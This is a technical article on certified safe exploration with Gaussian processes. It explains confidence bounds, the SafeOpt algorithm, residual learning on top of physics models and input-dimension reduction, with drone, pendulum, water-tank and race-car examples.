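# Physics models, residual learning and meta-learned priors in certified safe exploration

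## What a safe explorer must know before it starts

Safe exploration is the problem of learning about an unknown system by experiment without causing harm. It arises where a machine improves through its own trials and a bad trial is expensive or dangerous, for instance when engineers tune a robot on real hardware or doctors adjust an implanted stimulator. In certified safe exploration, the learner must show before each trial, from stated assumptions and the data so far, that the trial will stay within a given limit, at least with a high probability such as 99%.

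Data alone cannot provide that proof. A measurement covers one setting, and any claim about an untried setting rests on an assumption about how the two resemble each other. The prior is everything the learner assumes before it sees data from the new system. It determines how much the learner can infer about other settings from each measurement, and so how many trials it needs. That number grows quickly with the number of dimensions, so researchers who want to explore larger systems usually add physics, simulators or experience from related machines to the prior. The substantial assumptions already in the basic method are the baseline for judging those additions.

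### A drone that must not shake

In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) tuned the flight controller of a small quadrotor, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. The controller has two parameters, a time constant that sets how aggressively the drone moves toward its target position and a damping ratio that sets how strongly it resists overshooting. In each five-second test the drone had to move one metre sideways, and the team scored the flight by its tracking error. A small time constant gives a fast response but amplifies sensor noise, and a drone that oscillates around its target can crash. The team therefore required the angular velocity to stay below 0.5 radians per second.

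The safety margin g is 0.5 minus the highest angular velocity during the flight, in radians per second. A setting of the two parameters is safe if g is at least zero. It is hard to fly the manoeuvre while keeping the highest angular velocity below about 0.4, so g is typically smaller than 0.1. The only way to learn g at a setting is to fly with that setting and take a noisy reading.

Choosing g required prior knowledge. When the team constrained only the tracking error, the algorithm classed time constants as low as 0.3 as safe, and the experiment ended with a serious crash. The constraint left out what makes a drone crash, so better statistics would not have helped.

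### From a few flights to a prediction with error bars

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions in which the function's values at any finite list of settings have a joint normal distribution. A mean function and a kernel define it. The mean function is the prediction before any data, and the kernel gives the covariance between the function's values at two settings. Most papers set the mean to zero. An engineer with an approximate physical model can use the model's prediction as the mean instead, so the GP only has to learn the model's error.

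For the drone, Berkenkamp and colleagues used a Matérn kernel, a common choice for functions that are smooth but not extremely so:

k(a, a′) = κ² (1 + √3 r) exp(−√3 r), with r = distance between a and a′, divided by ℓ

Here κ is the prior standard deviation, so before any flight the GP gives a 68% probability that the value lies within κ of the prior mean. The lengthscale ℓ sets how quickly the correlation between the values at two settings falls with distance. With this kernel, the correlation is 0.48 at one lengthscale, 0.14 at two and 0.03 at three.

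After n flights with readings y, the GP has a new mean μ and a new standard deviation s at every setting a:

μ(a) = k(a)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

s²(a) = k(a, a) − k(a)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(a)

K is the table of kernel values among the settings already flown, k(a) lists the kernel values between those settings and a, and σ² is the noise variance. The new mean is a weighted sum of the readings, with most weight on nearby flights. The posterior standard deviation s is small near settings the drone has flown and returns to κ far from them.

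For the shaking margin, the team chose κ = 0.25, ℓ = 0.2 and a noise level of 0.1. With these values in the formula, one flight reduces uncertainty mostly at nearby settings. The standard deviation falls from 0.25 to 0.09 at the setting flown, but only to 0.22 one lengthscale away, and it barely changes two lengthscales away.

The formula for s does not contain the readings y, so as long as the kernel stays fixed, the uncertainty depends on where the drone has flown and not on the readings from there. A surprising reading moves the mean but leaves the error bars as wide as an expected one would have. If the kernel is wrong, these two equations will not widen the intervals to compensate.

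### How wide the interval has to be

The learner uses the GP to compute an interval for each setting a, μ(a) ± β s(a), where β is the confidence factor. It treats a setting as safe when the lower end of the interval is at or above the limit. Intervals are calibrated if they contain the true value with at least the stated probability.

Safe exploration needs confidence intervals that hold for all settings and all rounds at once, because the explorer uses thousands of them over many rounds and one bad interval can cause a crash. Under a normal distribution, β = 2 covers about 95% of cases, but only at one setting picked beforehand. The intervals must also hold for the one fixed function that describes this drone, not merely on average over functions drawn from the GP.

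Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, proved that the following choice suffices:

β = B + R √(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

With probability at least 1 − δ, the intervals then contain the true function everywhere and in every round. The symbols stand for four quantities:

- δ is the probability that any interval ever fails. It enters through a logarithm and is cheap to reduce: going from 1% to 0.1% adds only 2.3 inside the bracket.
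- R bounds the measurement noise. The noise must be "sub-Gaussian", which means roughly that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation R. Zero-mean noise that never leaves the range from −R to R qualifies.
- B is an upper limit on the complexity of the unknown function, as the kernel measures it.
- γ is the information gain, the most that the measurements made so far could have revealed about the function under the kernel.

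The formula is a sum because the prediction error has two parts. Even with noise-free readings, the GP's mean would miss the true function by at most B times s. Noise in the readings adds an error of at most s times the square-root term. In this theorem, s comes from a GP whose noise variance is 1 + 2/T, where T is the number of planned rounds, whatever the real noise is.

B needs more explanation. Every kernel defines a family of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). The family contains every weighted sum of copies of the kernel centred at different points, f = Σ αᵢ k(·, xᵢ), together with the limits of such sums. The squared norm of such a sum is Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ). A function that swings high, or that changes fast compared with the lengthscale, has a large norm. In the other direction, a bound on the norm limits how much the function can differ between two points:

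|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ‖f‖ √(k(x, x) + k(y, y) − 2k(x, y))

The same function has different norms under different kernels, so a value of B is meaningful only for a given kernel. B is also the least tangible number in the formula, and Fiedler, Menn and colleagues argue in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) that nobody can yet derive it from realistic knowledge of a system. Assuming a finite B is also different from assuming that the function was drawn from the GP. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues point out in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009) that such functions almost surely have infinite norm, because they are rougher than the members of the RKHS.

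The information gain from a given set of measured settings is ½ log det(I + σ⁻²K). Each new measurement adds ½ log(1 + s²/σ²), where s is the standard deviation at that setting just before it is measured, so a flight at a setting where the GP is already certain adds almost nothing. The γ in the formula is the largest information gain possible from any choice of the same number of settings. Loosely, it is the number of separate facts about the function that the kernel does not determine.

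A better prior speeds up exploration by lowering γ. As Berkenkamp and colleagues put it, the more the prior already encodes, the less information the same number of samples can add. A smaller γ gives a smaller β and narrower intervals, so the learner can certify new settings sooner. This gain is valid only if the true function still has a norm below B under the more restrictive kernel. Doubling the lengthscale, for example, always lowers γ, but it also raises the norm of any function that varies quickly, possibly to infinity.

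Experimenters have mostly picked the factor by hand instead of using the formula. Berkenkamp and colleagues set it to 2 in one of their drone tests, and other groups used 3 or 4. Fiedler and colleagues knew of no earlier implementation of this family of methods that used a theoretically sound factor, and they note that a hand-picked constant voids the guarantee.

### The SafeOpt loop

The algorithm behind the drone experiment extends SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015). It works on a finite list of candidate settings and starts from a few that are assumed to be safe. Each round runs as follows.

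1. Certify a safe set. Take a setting a that is already safe, and let l(a) be the lower end of its interval. Another setting a′ joins the safe set if l(a) − L · distance(a, a′) is still at or above the limit. L is a Lipschitz constant, a bound on how much the function can change per unit of distance.
2. Pick out the useful members of the safe set. Some could be the best setting, because the upper end of their interval lies above the highest lower end anywhere in the set. Others could enlarge the set: if their true value lay at the upper end of the interval, at least one new setting would become safe.
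3. Among these, test the setting with the widest interval.
4. Update the GP with the reading. Intersect the new intervals with the old ones, so that no interval ever grows.
5. Recompute the safe set and repeat, until the widest remaining interval is narrower than a chosen accuracy ε.

SafeOpt benefits from deliberately testing settings that could enlarge the safe set. Sui and colleagues compared it with a simpler rule that also stays inside the safe set but always tests the setting with the highest upper bound. On 100 random functions, the simpler rule did worse on average. It sometimes left unpromising settings at the edge of the safe set untested, although testing them was the only way to reach better settings beyond.

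The guarantee has two parts, which hold jointly with probability at least 1 − δ. Every setting that the algorithm tests is safe. And after a finite number of rounds t, the algorithm has found a setting within ε of the best one it could safely reach. That number is the smallest t for which

t / (β² γ) ≥ C (N + 1) / ε²

where N is the number of safely reachable settings and C depends only on the noise.

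Safely reachable settings are those that one could certify by stepping outwards repeatedly from the starting set. If a band of dangerous settings separates the starting set from a better region, SafeOpt never reaches that region. The starting set therefore limits the final result as well as the first few trials.

If all the intervals contain the true values, every certified setting is safe. The chance of any unsafe test is therefore at most the chance that some interval fails, which is δ. Safety depends on calibration and on L, and the choice among certified settings affects only the speed.

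The confidence factor in the original paper was far too large for practical use. The paper's notation is also easy to misread, because B bounds the squared norm and β is the square of the factor. With γ = 10, thirty rounds and δ = 1%, the factor is about 1,240, while Chowdhury and Gopalan's formula gives B + 5.6 R. The comparison is rough, since the two factors multiply standard deviations from differently configured GPs, but the later formula makes it realistic to consider calibrated intervals on a real machine.

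Berkenkamp and colleagues extended SafeOpt to handle several constraints. In their experiments they dropped the Lipschitz constant and counted a setting as safe when its confidence interval lay above the limit. This version is still proven safe, but it is no longer proven to explore everything reachable. In one test they tuned the two gains of a simpler controller over a range that included gains certain to crash the drone. Thirty flights were enough to map the performance function reliably, and none of them used an unsafe setting.

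### The knowledge hidden in the conditions

The theorem requires five things from the user before the first trial. A safe explorer has no tuning phase in which to find them, because the limit applies from the first flight.

A safe explorer first needs a kernel, with its lengthscales and prior standard deviation. For the drone, the team chose these by judgement and then kept them fixed. Refitting them during exploration would have been risky because the algorithm picks its own data, and a lengthscale fitted to such data can yield intervals that miss the true values. In a study of spinal cord stimulation in rats, Sui and colleagues instead fitted the kernel to 351 earlier stimulations, covering 126 electrode configurations, and then simulated safe exploration on those data. So even the basic method has used a prior learned from earlier experiments.

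The explorer must also know the norm bound B and the noise bound R. R is easier to set than B because a sensor's errors have a physical meaning and engineers can study them separately. The Lipschitz constant L, which some algorithms use, is also easy to interpret, as a maximum slope. In their synthetic test, Sui and colleagues estimated L from the gradients of functions drawn from the GP, so their estimate follows from the kernel and provides no independent check.

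Finally, the explorer needs an initial safe set, because without one the loop has no starting point for certification. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that simulation or domain knowledge can often supply controller settings that are safe but perform badly. Their drone started with a time constant of 0.9 and a damping ratio of 0.8, which made it stable but sluggish.

### Why more dimensions cost more

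A flight is informative over a distance of about one lengthscale. If the region of interest is ten lengthscales wide in every direction, it contains a hundred patches one lengthscale wide when there are two parameters, and a million when there are six.

Bounds on the information gain γ show the same thing more precisely. For a linear function of d inputs, Srinivas and colleagues showed that γ grows no faster than d log t, where t is the number of measurements. For the squared-exponential kernel, which assumes extremely smooth functions, their bound is (log t)^(d+1). *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny, 2020) tightened the earlier bound for Matérn kernels to t^(d/(2ν+d)), up to logarithmic factors, where ν measures the assumed smoothness. Known lower bounds match this rate, so a better proof cannot remove the growth with dimension.

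The drone's kernel has ν = 3/2, so the exponent is 0.4 with two inputs, 0.67 with six and 0.8 with twelve. In SafeOpt's condition β² grows roughly like γ, so with two inputs the left-hand side grows only like t^0.2, and halving ε multiplies the required number of rounds by about a thousand. With three inputs the exponent reaches 0.5 and the left-hand side stops growing at this rate. The theorem still gives a finite number of rounds, but only because the list of candidates is finite. These are worst-case bounds, and thirty flights were enough to tune the drone's gains, so the bounds are a better guide to the trend than to how many rounds a particular experiment will need.

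Weaker smoothness assumptions make learning even slower. If the learner knows only a Lipschitz constant, its average shortfall from the best setting after t trials with d inputs falls no faster than t^(−1/(d+2)), even without a safety constraint. At that rate, halving the shortfall takes 16 times as many trials with two inputs and 256 times as many with six.

Computation also grows with the number of dimensions. SafeOpt checks every candidate setting in every round, and it compares candidates inside the safe set with those outside to find settings that could enlarge the set. The synthetic test of Sui and colleagues used a grid of 50 by 50, or 2,500 settings. The same resolution in six dimensions means 15.6 billion. Some later methods avoid the grid. The method in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, for example, selects informative safe settings directly from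 the GP posterior. This removes the computational obstacle, but the statistical one remains. Berkenkamp and colleagues called their own method mostly applicable to low-dimensional problems because of both obstacles, as optimising over settings is computationally demanding and suitable GP priors are hard to define in many dimensions.

### Four meanings of "dimension"

A claim that a method explores safely in so many dimensions can refer to at least four different quantities.

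The state dimension is how many numbers describe the system at one moment. For the drone it is twelve, with three each for position, velocity, orientation and angular velocity. The input dimension is how many numbers go into the function the learner has to estimate, and the output dimension is how many come out. The last quantity is the number of parameters the learner adapts, which may be controller settings or model weights.

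| | Tuning the drone's controller | Learning the drone's full dynamics | Recommending films |
|---|---|---|---|
| State dimension | 12 | 12 | none |
| Inputs of the learned function | 2 | 16 (12 states, 4 commands) | 20 |
| Outputs | 2 (tracking error, shaking margin) | 12 | 1 |
| Parameters adapted | 2 | depends on the model | 20 |

The drone is thus a twelve-dimensional system, but the experiment explores a two-dimensional space, and the bounds on γ depend on the dimension of that space. When the team later transferred knowledge from slow circular flights to faster ones, they added flying speed as an input, which made the learning problem three-dimensional although the drone had not changed. Extra outputs cause less difficulty than extra inputs. Each flight then yields several readings, and γ grows with the total number of readings instead of the number of flights.

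The film column comes from another test by Sui and colleagues, who wanted to recommend films without ever suggesting one the user would dislike. The data set held 1,682 films, but they described each one by 20 features learned from other users' ratings and modelled a new user's rating as a weighted sum of those features. The only unknowns about the user were the 20 weights, and the other users' ratings also supplied a prior for these.

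## Learning only the error of a physical model

Engineers usually have roughly correct equations for a machine before they switch it on, and the errors in those equations often have known causes. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm. Its equations leave out contact with the surroundings, engineers know its centres of mass and moments of inertia only approximately, and wear changes the arm over time.

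A learner can keep such equations and learn only their error. Let x be the state of the system, u the command and x′ the state one time step later. Then

x′ = h(x, u) + g(x, u) + w

Here h is the nominal model, g is the residual and w is noise. The engineer supplies h, and the GP has to learn g from observed steps. Together, h and g make up the true dynamics f.

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, tested this on a simulated pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. Let θ be the angle from upright, ω the angular velocity, u the torque, m the mass, l the length and η the friction coefficient. The angular acceleration is

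(9.81/l) sin θ − ηω/(ml²) + u/(ml²)

Their nominal model replaced sin θ by θ, ignored friction and assumed a mass M that was too low. Subtracting it leaves

(9.81/l)(sin θ − θ) − ηω/(ml²) + (1/(ml²) − 1/(Ml²)) u

The last two terms are linear in ω and u, and only the first is nonlinear. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) used the same kind of nominal model for a pendulum of 0.15 kg and 0.5 m with η = 0.1. With those values, the nonlinear term is about 0.4 rad/s² at half a radian from upright, while friction at 1 rad/s contributes 2.7 rad/s². Most of the residual near upright was therefore linear. Both teams added a linear kernel to a Matérn kernel, which suits such a residual because a linear kernel lets measurements at a few states inform predictions at all the others.

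### One update, written two ways

There are two common ways to set up the GP. Koller and colleagues subtract h from every measured next state and fit a GP with mean zero to the differences. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead place the GP on the whole dynamics and use the nominal model as its prior mean. The two give identical predictions. Write z for the pair (x, u), Z for the inputs measured so far and y for the next states observed there. With h as the prior mean, the prediction for f after the data is

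h(z) + k(z)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ (y − h(Z))

The second term is what a zero-mean GP predicts for g from the differences y − h(Z). Adding h(z) to this prediction therefore gives the same result as modelling f directly with h as the prior mean. The posterior standard deviation s is also the same, because its formula contains neither y nor h. A system with several state variables needs one such prediction for each.

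Here is a single update with made-up numbers. A trolley is moving at 1.0 m/s, and the nominal model predicts that the current command will bring it to 1.20 m/s at the next step. The GP that models the residual has a Matérn kernel with prior standard deviation κ = 0.1 m/s, and the measurement noise is σ = 0.02 m/s. The sensor then reads 1.12 m/s.

1. Subtract the nominal prediction. The observed residual is 1.12 − 1.20 = −0.08.
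2. Allow for noise. The GP multiplies the observation by κ²/(κ² + σ²) = 0.96, which gives an estimated residual of −0.077.
3. Add the nominal prediction back. The new prediction is 1.123 m/s, and its standard deviation has fallen from 0.1 to 0.02.
4. Carry the correction to other inputs. One lengthscale away, where the correlation is 0.48, the estimated residual is −0.037 and the standard deviation is 0.088. If the nominal model predicts 1.30 m/s there, the new prediction is 1.263 m/s.

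Many lengthscales from the data, the correction vanishes and the prediction is the nominal model's alone, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A zero-mean GP on the whole dynamics would predict a speed of zero there. The nominal model thus matters most in regions the learner has not yet visited.

### A smaller norm bound

In Chowdhury and Gopalan's formula, β = B + R √(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))), B has to bound the norm of the whole dynamics f if the GP models f with mean zero. If the learner first subtracts a nominal model h, B only has to bound the norm of f − h, so it can be much smaller when h is a good model.

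Take R = 0.1, γ = 20 and δ = 0.01. The noise term is then 0.1 × √(2 × 25.6), or about 0.72, whatever the GP is modelling. Only B differs:

| The GP learns | Norm bound B | β | Samples needed, if they scale with β² |
|---|---|---|---|
| the whole dynamics | 10 | 10.7 | 1 |
| the residual of a good model | 1 | 1.7 | about 1/39 |
| the residual of a poor model | 12 | 12.7 | about 1.4 |

The β² scaling comes from exploration theorems such as SafeOpt's and one of the same form that Berkenkamp and colleagues proved for learning dynamics. The factor of 39 is a rough estimate because γ grows with the number of samples.

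The saving also depends on the noise term. Both pendulum papers use an older form of the confidence factor, B + 4R √(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)), whose noise term is 2.0 for the same values. The two factors are then 12.0 and 3.0, and the saving drops from 39 times to 16 times. Without noise, it would be 100 times. A better nominal model therefore helps most when measurements are precise, because it does not reduce the noise term.

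Part of the benefit of learning only a model's error requires no physics. A machine's state changes little in one short time step, so the trivial model h(x, u) = x, which predicts no change, already accounts for much of f. A fair test of a physical model would compare its residual with that of the trivial model, and the gain would be smaller than in a comparison with mean zero.

In the method of Vignola and colleagues, B has two more roles. Their learner must start with a policy that is safe for every possible dynamics within B√k(z, z) of the nominal model, and if B is too large no such policy exists. The learner then draws random dynamics functions from the GP and demands safety on all of them, so that with high probability at least one is close to the truth. The number of functions it must draw is roughly

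ln(1/δ) × exp(d (B²/2 + φ))

where d is the number of state variables and φ depends on the kernel and on how close the nearest function has to be. With two state variables, raising B from 1 to 2 multiplies the number by 20, and raising it to 10 multiplies it by about 10⁴³. These functions exist only in the computer, so the price is computing time and not trials on the machine. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice, although the formal guarantee relies on the full number.

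### The dimension stays the same

Subtracting h does not change the information gain γ, which depends only on the kernel, the noise level and the inputs. The pendulum's residual and its full dynamics both have three inputs (angle, angular velocity and torque), and for a pole balanced on a moving cart both have five. The bounds on γ therefore keep the same exponents, and the number of trials grows just as steeply with dimension. In the analysis of Vignola and colleagues, the number of episodes needed grows with the cube of γ, and a better prior mean does not change this. To reduce γ, the engineer has to change the kernel or remove inputs from the function to be learned.

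A good nominal model does allow one natural change to the kernel. If residuals are ten times smaller than the dynamics, the engineer can choose a κ that is ten times smaller. The norm of any given function then becomes ten times larger, so Bκ is the same as if the engineer had kept κ and lowered B. But γ falls, because dividing κ² by 100 has the same effect on it as multiplying the noise variance by 100. The exponents stay the same because the kernel's shape has not changed. The engineer therefore gains a constant factor, and each added input still makes learning harder by the same proportion.

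The choice of κ matters in practice because experimenters usually pick β by hand, and both pendulum teams fixed it at 2. With β and the kernel fixed, the interval β s has the same width whether the nominal model is perfect, bad or absent. The model only moves the interval's centre. The factor of 39 therefore applies only to the theorem. In these experiments, confidence in the model could narrow the intervals only through the choice of kernel.

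### When the residual is harder to learn than the whole

If the kernel's function space contains both f and h, the squared norm of the residual is

‖f − h‖² = ‖f‖² − 2⟨f, h⟩ + ‖h‖²

where ⟨f, h⟩ is the inner product that belongs to the norm. Subtraction helps only if ‖h‖² is less than 2⟨f, h⟩. A nominal model with exactly the right shape but the wrong strength passes this test as long as it is less than twice too strong. For the torque term of the pendulum, that means the assumed mass must be more than half the true one. A nominal model whose shape has nothing to do with the truth always makes matters worse. If f has norm 10, and h has norm 6.6 and an inner product of zero with f, the residual has norm 12, as in the last row of the table above.

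The norm can also differ greatly from the size of the error. In *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues (2026) simulated a system with speed v and acceleration −2v + v² + u. Linearising it at rest gives −2v + u, so the residual is v². At v = 5 and u = 0, the nominal model predicts an acceleration of −10, but the true value is +15. The residual of 25 is larger in magnitude than the prediction it corrects. Under the kernel (1 + vv′)², however, the squared norm is 1 for the residual and 3 for the full acceleration with u = 0, so the residual is the easier function to learn.

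In the opposite case, a nominal model is accurate everywhere but leaves a residual with a huge norm. This is more dangerous because an engineer who compares predictions with measurements will not notice it. It can happen when the model contains fine structure that the real system lacks. Under the drone's Matérn kernel, a sine wave with a wavelength of about six lengthscales has the same norm as one with a tenth of the wavelength and 4% of the height. A lookup table with straight lines between its entries is even worse, because it has a kink at every entry and this kernel's function space contains only functions whose slope is continuous. If the true dynamics are smooth, their norm is finite, but subtracting such a table makes it infinite, even if the table is never off by more than 1%.

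Whether friction is easy to learn as a residual depends on its type. The pendulum models left out viscous friction, which is easy to learn because it is proportional to speed and therefore a linear residual. Dry friction is a roughly constant force that reverses when the motion reverses, which leaves at least a kink in the function that predicts the next speed. Because of that kink, the whole dynamics and the residual of a frictionless model both have infinite norm under the drone's kernel, so no value of B is correct for either.

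Contact causes the same difficulty when a foot or a gripper touches something and the force rises abruptly. A nominal model with the right contact position and strength would remove the jump and leave a smooth residual. But if the model puts the ground a centimetre too high, the residual has two jumps, one at the assumed height and one at the true height. The existing theorems also exclude nominal models with jumps, because Berkenkamp and colleagues require h to have a bounded slope, and Koller and colleagues require it to be twice continuously differentiable.

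The second test system of Tonini and colleagues has a similar flaw, although it involves no contact. It consists of three connected water tanks, and the flow between neighbours varies with the square root of the difference in their levels. That function has an infinite slope where the levels are equal. A function with a finite norm under a differentiable kernel has a bounded slope, so this residual has no finite norm under the usual smooth kernels, although the method assumes a smooth one. This affected the tanks unevenly. With the squared-exponential kernel, intervals meant to contain 95% of the test values contained 99.6% for the first tank, 97.1% for the third and only 54.3% for the middle one, which exchanges water with both neighbours. With a Matérn kernel of ν = 5/2, the middle tank's intervals contained 93.6%.

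### What the methods knew, learned and certified

The nominal model is only one part of the prior in each of these methods.

| | Known beforehand | Learned | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkenkamp and colleagues | nominal model, bounds on slopes, an energy-like function, a policy that is safe near the goal | residual in state and command | a region from which the current policy returns to the goal |
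| Koller and colleagues | nominal model, a backup controller and the region where it is safe | residual in state and command | a way back to the safe region at every step |
| Tonini and colleagues | linear model, a controller that stabilises it, an energy-like function | residual in the state only | one step at a time, that the energy-like function falls |
| Vignola and colleagues | prior mean, norm bound, the existence of a safe starting policy | difference from the prior mean | expected total cost per episode below a limit |

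Berkenkamp and colleagues certify stability with a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, like the energy of a ball in a bowl. If every step from inside a region bounded by one of the function's level curves lowers its value, the system stays in the region and ends at the goal. The GP gives only an interval for the next state, so the learner uses it to compute an upper limit on the function's next value. It checks on a grid of states that this limit is below the current value by a margin that accounts for the states between grid points. It then takes measurements where the GP's interval is widest, using only states and commands that keep the system inside the region, and repeats the check with an improved policy.

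The nominal model can supply more than the prior mean. The energy of the physical model is a natural candidate for the Lyapunov function, and in the experiment the starting policy was the best policy for the nominal dynamics. Using the model for the starting policy is riskier, because a policy that is less safe than assumed can let the pendulum fall before the learner has any data, whereas a badly chosen Lyapunov function fails the check in more places and leaves a smaller certified region.

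After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown and still lay inside the true one, and the pendulum never fell. But the fixed factor of 2 weakens the certificate because, as the team points out, the decrease then holds with high probability at each state separately, not at all states together. The grid also limits scaling, and learning a residual does not remove this limit, because the check has to cover the state space however good h is.

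Koller and colleagues avoid the grid by using a form of model predictive control, in which the controller plans several moves ahead at each step, carries out the first and plans again. For each planned step it computes an ellipsoid that contains the next state with high probability. To get this ellipsoid, the controller maps the previous one through a linearised h, shifts the result by the GP's mean, and enlarges it to cover the GP's interval and the approximation errors. The last ellipsoid must lie inside the region where the backup controller is safe. If the controller finds no such plan at the next step, it follows the rest of the old plan and then hands over to the backup controller. It therefore always has a way to return the system to the safe region, and the safety guarantee holds for the whole time of operation with probability at least 1 − δ.

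Longer plans let the system go further from the safe region, but the ellipsoids grow with every step. In the pendulum test, which began with 25 measurements from inside the safe region, four-step plans gathered the most information. With one-step plans, the learner soon ran out of new states to visit, and with five-step plans, the last ellipsoid was at first too large to allow much exploration.

An extended version of this work, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, added a simulated cart that carries an upright pole along a rail. The cart had to stop at 2.6 on a rail that ended at 3.0, so it could hardly overshoot. The team ran eight attempts in a row and repeated the series six times, which makes 48 attempts per setting. They compared the method with a controller that used the same kind of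 GP but planned no way back:

| Steps planned for performance | Failures without a way back | Failures with a way back | Final cost without | Final cost with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% | 0% | 282 | over 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 0% | 164 | 661 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 0% | 153 | 163 |

With the longest plans, ensuring safety barely reduced performance. But this comparison shows the benefit of the planned return, not of the nominal model h. No pendulum test omitted h, so the tests do not show how many measurements it saved.

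The backup controllers also used information that was not in h. In the 2018 pendulum test, the team derived the controller from the nominal model but its safe region from the true dynamics. In the 2019 tests, they derived both from the true system. This is legitimate in a simulation that tests the exploration method, but an engineer with a real machine would have to establish the safe region another way.

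Tonini and colleagues' method needs less computation. Their nominal model is linear and some feedback controller can stabilise it. Engineers in the process industry often have such a model. At each step, the method solves a small quadratic program to find the command closest to that controller's output for which the Lyapunov function decreases even under the worst residual within the GP's interval. The program is small enough to solve in real time. If no command satisfies the condition, the program allows a violation at a penalty, so it always returns a command. The theorem covers only the steps without such a violation.

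Both simulated systems stayed within their limits throughout. The water levels remained between 45% and 87% for about 2,000 seconds, whereas without the safety condition one tank briefly dropped to 44.8%. On the two-dimensional system, the certified set grew by 27.7% over twelve rounds. During the first three of those rounds, however, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true residual at only 37% of the test points. Since the system stayed within its limits even while the method was certifying states from mostly wrong intervals, a run without violations is weak evidence that the certificates were valid.

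The kernel comparison on that system shows how easily this happens. The true residual was v², and a quadratic kernel learned it almost perfectly. With the same data, the squared-exponential kernel had 34% coverage, and the two Matérn kernels had 27% and 74.5%. The team lists the method's dependence on calibrated uncertainty as a limitation and recommends regular coverage checks and wider intervals.

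Vignola and colleagues give a weaker safety guarantee than the other three. Their limit applies to the expected total cost of an episode, so a single run may exceed it. In return, their theorem covers general policies and guarantees a nearly optimal policy among those the learner can reach safely. To ensure exploration, the algorithm requires each new policy to pass through states where the GP's total uncertainty is above a threshold. It stops once no safe policy meets this requirement, because too little is left to learn.

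The GP version was tested on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart. Over five repetitions, the cost stayed within its limit in every episode. A variant that applied the limit only to the GP's mean prediction exceeded it in both tasks. Correcting the nominal model without accounting for the GP's uncertainty was therefore not enough for safety, even on systems this small.

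The team also ran the algorithm on a remote-controlled race car that made 60 control decisions per second and had to reach a goal behind an obstacle. The car's observations had 45 dimensions because they included the last five measurements. The algorithm kept the car safe while improving on its starting policy. The GP theorem does not cover this result, because the team replaced the GP with a set of neural networks and took the prior from recorded drives of the real car.

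## Reducing the inputs and outputs that have to be learned

The pendulum's residual had the same three inputs as its full dynamics. To learn a function of fewer inputs, engineers must know from physics which outputs the nominal model can get wrong and which quantities the error depends on. Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger (2017), in *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression*, write such a model as

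x′ = h(x, u) + B_d (g(z) + w)

Here z is a short list of quantities computed from the state x and the command u, and g(z) is a list of learned corrections. The fixed matrix B_d adds each correction to the states it affects. A state whose row in B_d is zero follows the nominal model exactly.

One example is a simulated underwater vehicle. Its state is the pitch angle, the vertical velocity and the pitch velocity, and the command is the rudder angle. A linear model describes level travel well but leaves out the water's nonlinear friction. That friction depends on how the vehicle is moving, so z contains only the two velocities, and g(z) contains two accelerations. With a time step of 0.1 s, B_d multiplies the error in pitch acceleration by 0.1 to correct the pitch velocity and by 0.1²/2 = 0.005 to correct the pitch angle, so the angle needs no learned function of its own. A GP for the full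 residual would have four inputs and three outputs, while this one has two of each.

### What fewer inputs save

With the squared-exponential kernel, the bound on the information gain γ after T measurements is (log T)^7 for six inputs and (log T)^3 for two. Increasing T from a thousand to a million doubles log T, which multiplies the six-input bound by 128 and the two-input bound by 8.

These expressions omit constant factors that depend on d and the kernel, so they do not give actual amounts of information. At T = 1,000 they come to about 750,000 and 330, but γ cannot exceed about 990 after a thousand measurements, because with the drone's prior standard deviation of 0.25 and noise of 0.1, each measurement adds at most ½ log(1 + 6.25) = 0.99. The six-input expression is larger than T until T reaches about two billion. For realistic numbers of trials, the earlier count of patches one lengthscale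 wide is a better guide to the saving.

Removing outputs saves fewer trials than removing inputs, but it saves computation and avoids needless caution. For example, a car's velocity is by definition the rate at which its position changes, so using a GP to learn the position would add uncertainty about a relation that is already known. A controller that plans thirty steps ahead would carry that uncertainty through the whole plan.

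### Racing cars

Hewing and colleagues also raced real miniature cars. The car's state has six parts: two position coordinates, heading, forward velocity, sideways velocity and yaw rate, which is how fast the car turns. The commands are motor power and steering angle. Geometry determines how position and heading follow from the velocities. The uncertain part is the tyre and motor forces, which directly affect only the two velocities and the yaw rate, so the GP needs three outputs. These forces do not depend on the car's position or, on a level floor, its heading, so the GP needs five inputs instead of eight: the three velocity states and the two commands.

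In a preliminary simulation, Hewing, Liniger and Zeilinger (2017), in *Cautious NMPC with Gaussian Process Dynamics for Autonomous Miniature Race Cars*, reduced only the outputs, learning the same three corrections from all eight inputs. They changed every parameter of the simulated car by up to 15%, drove one lap with the uncorrected model and fitted the GP to 350 data points from that lap. The lap time fell from 9.45 to 8.67 seconds, compared with 8.64 seconds for a controller that had the true equations.

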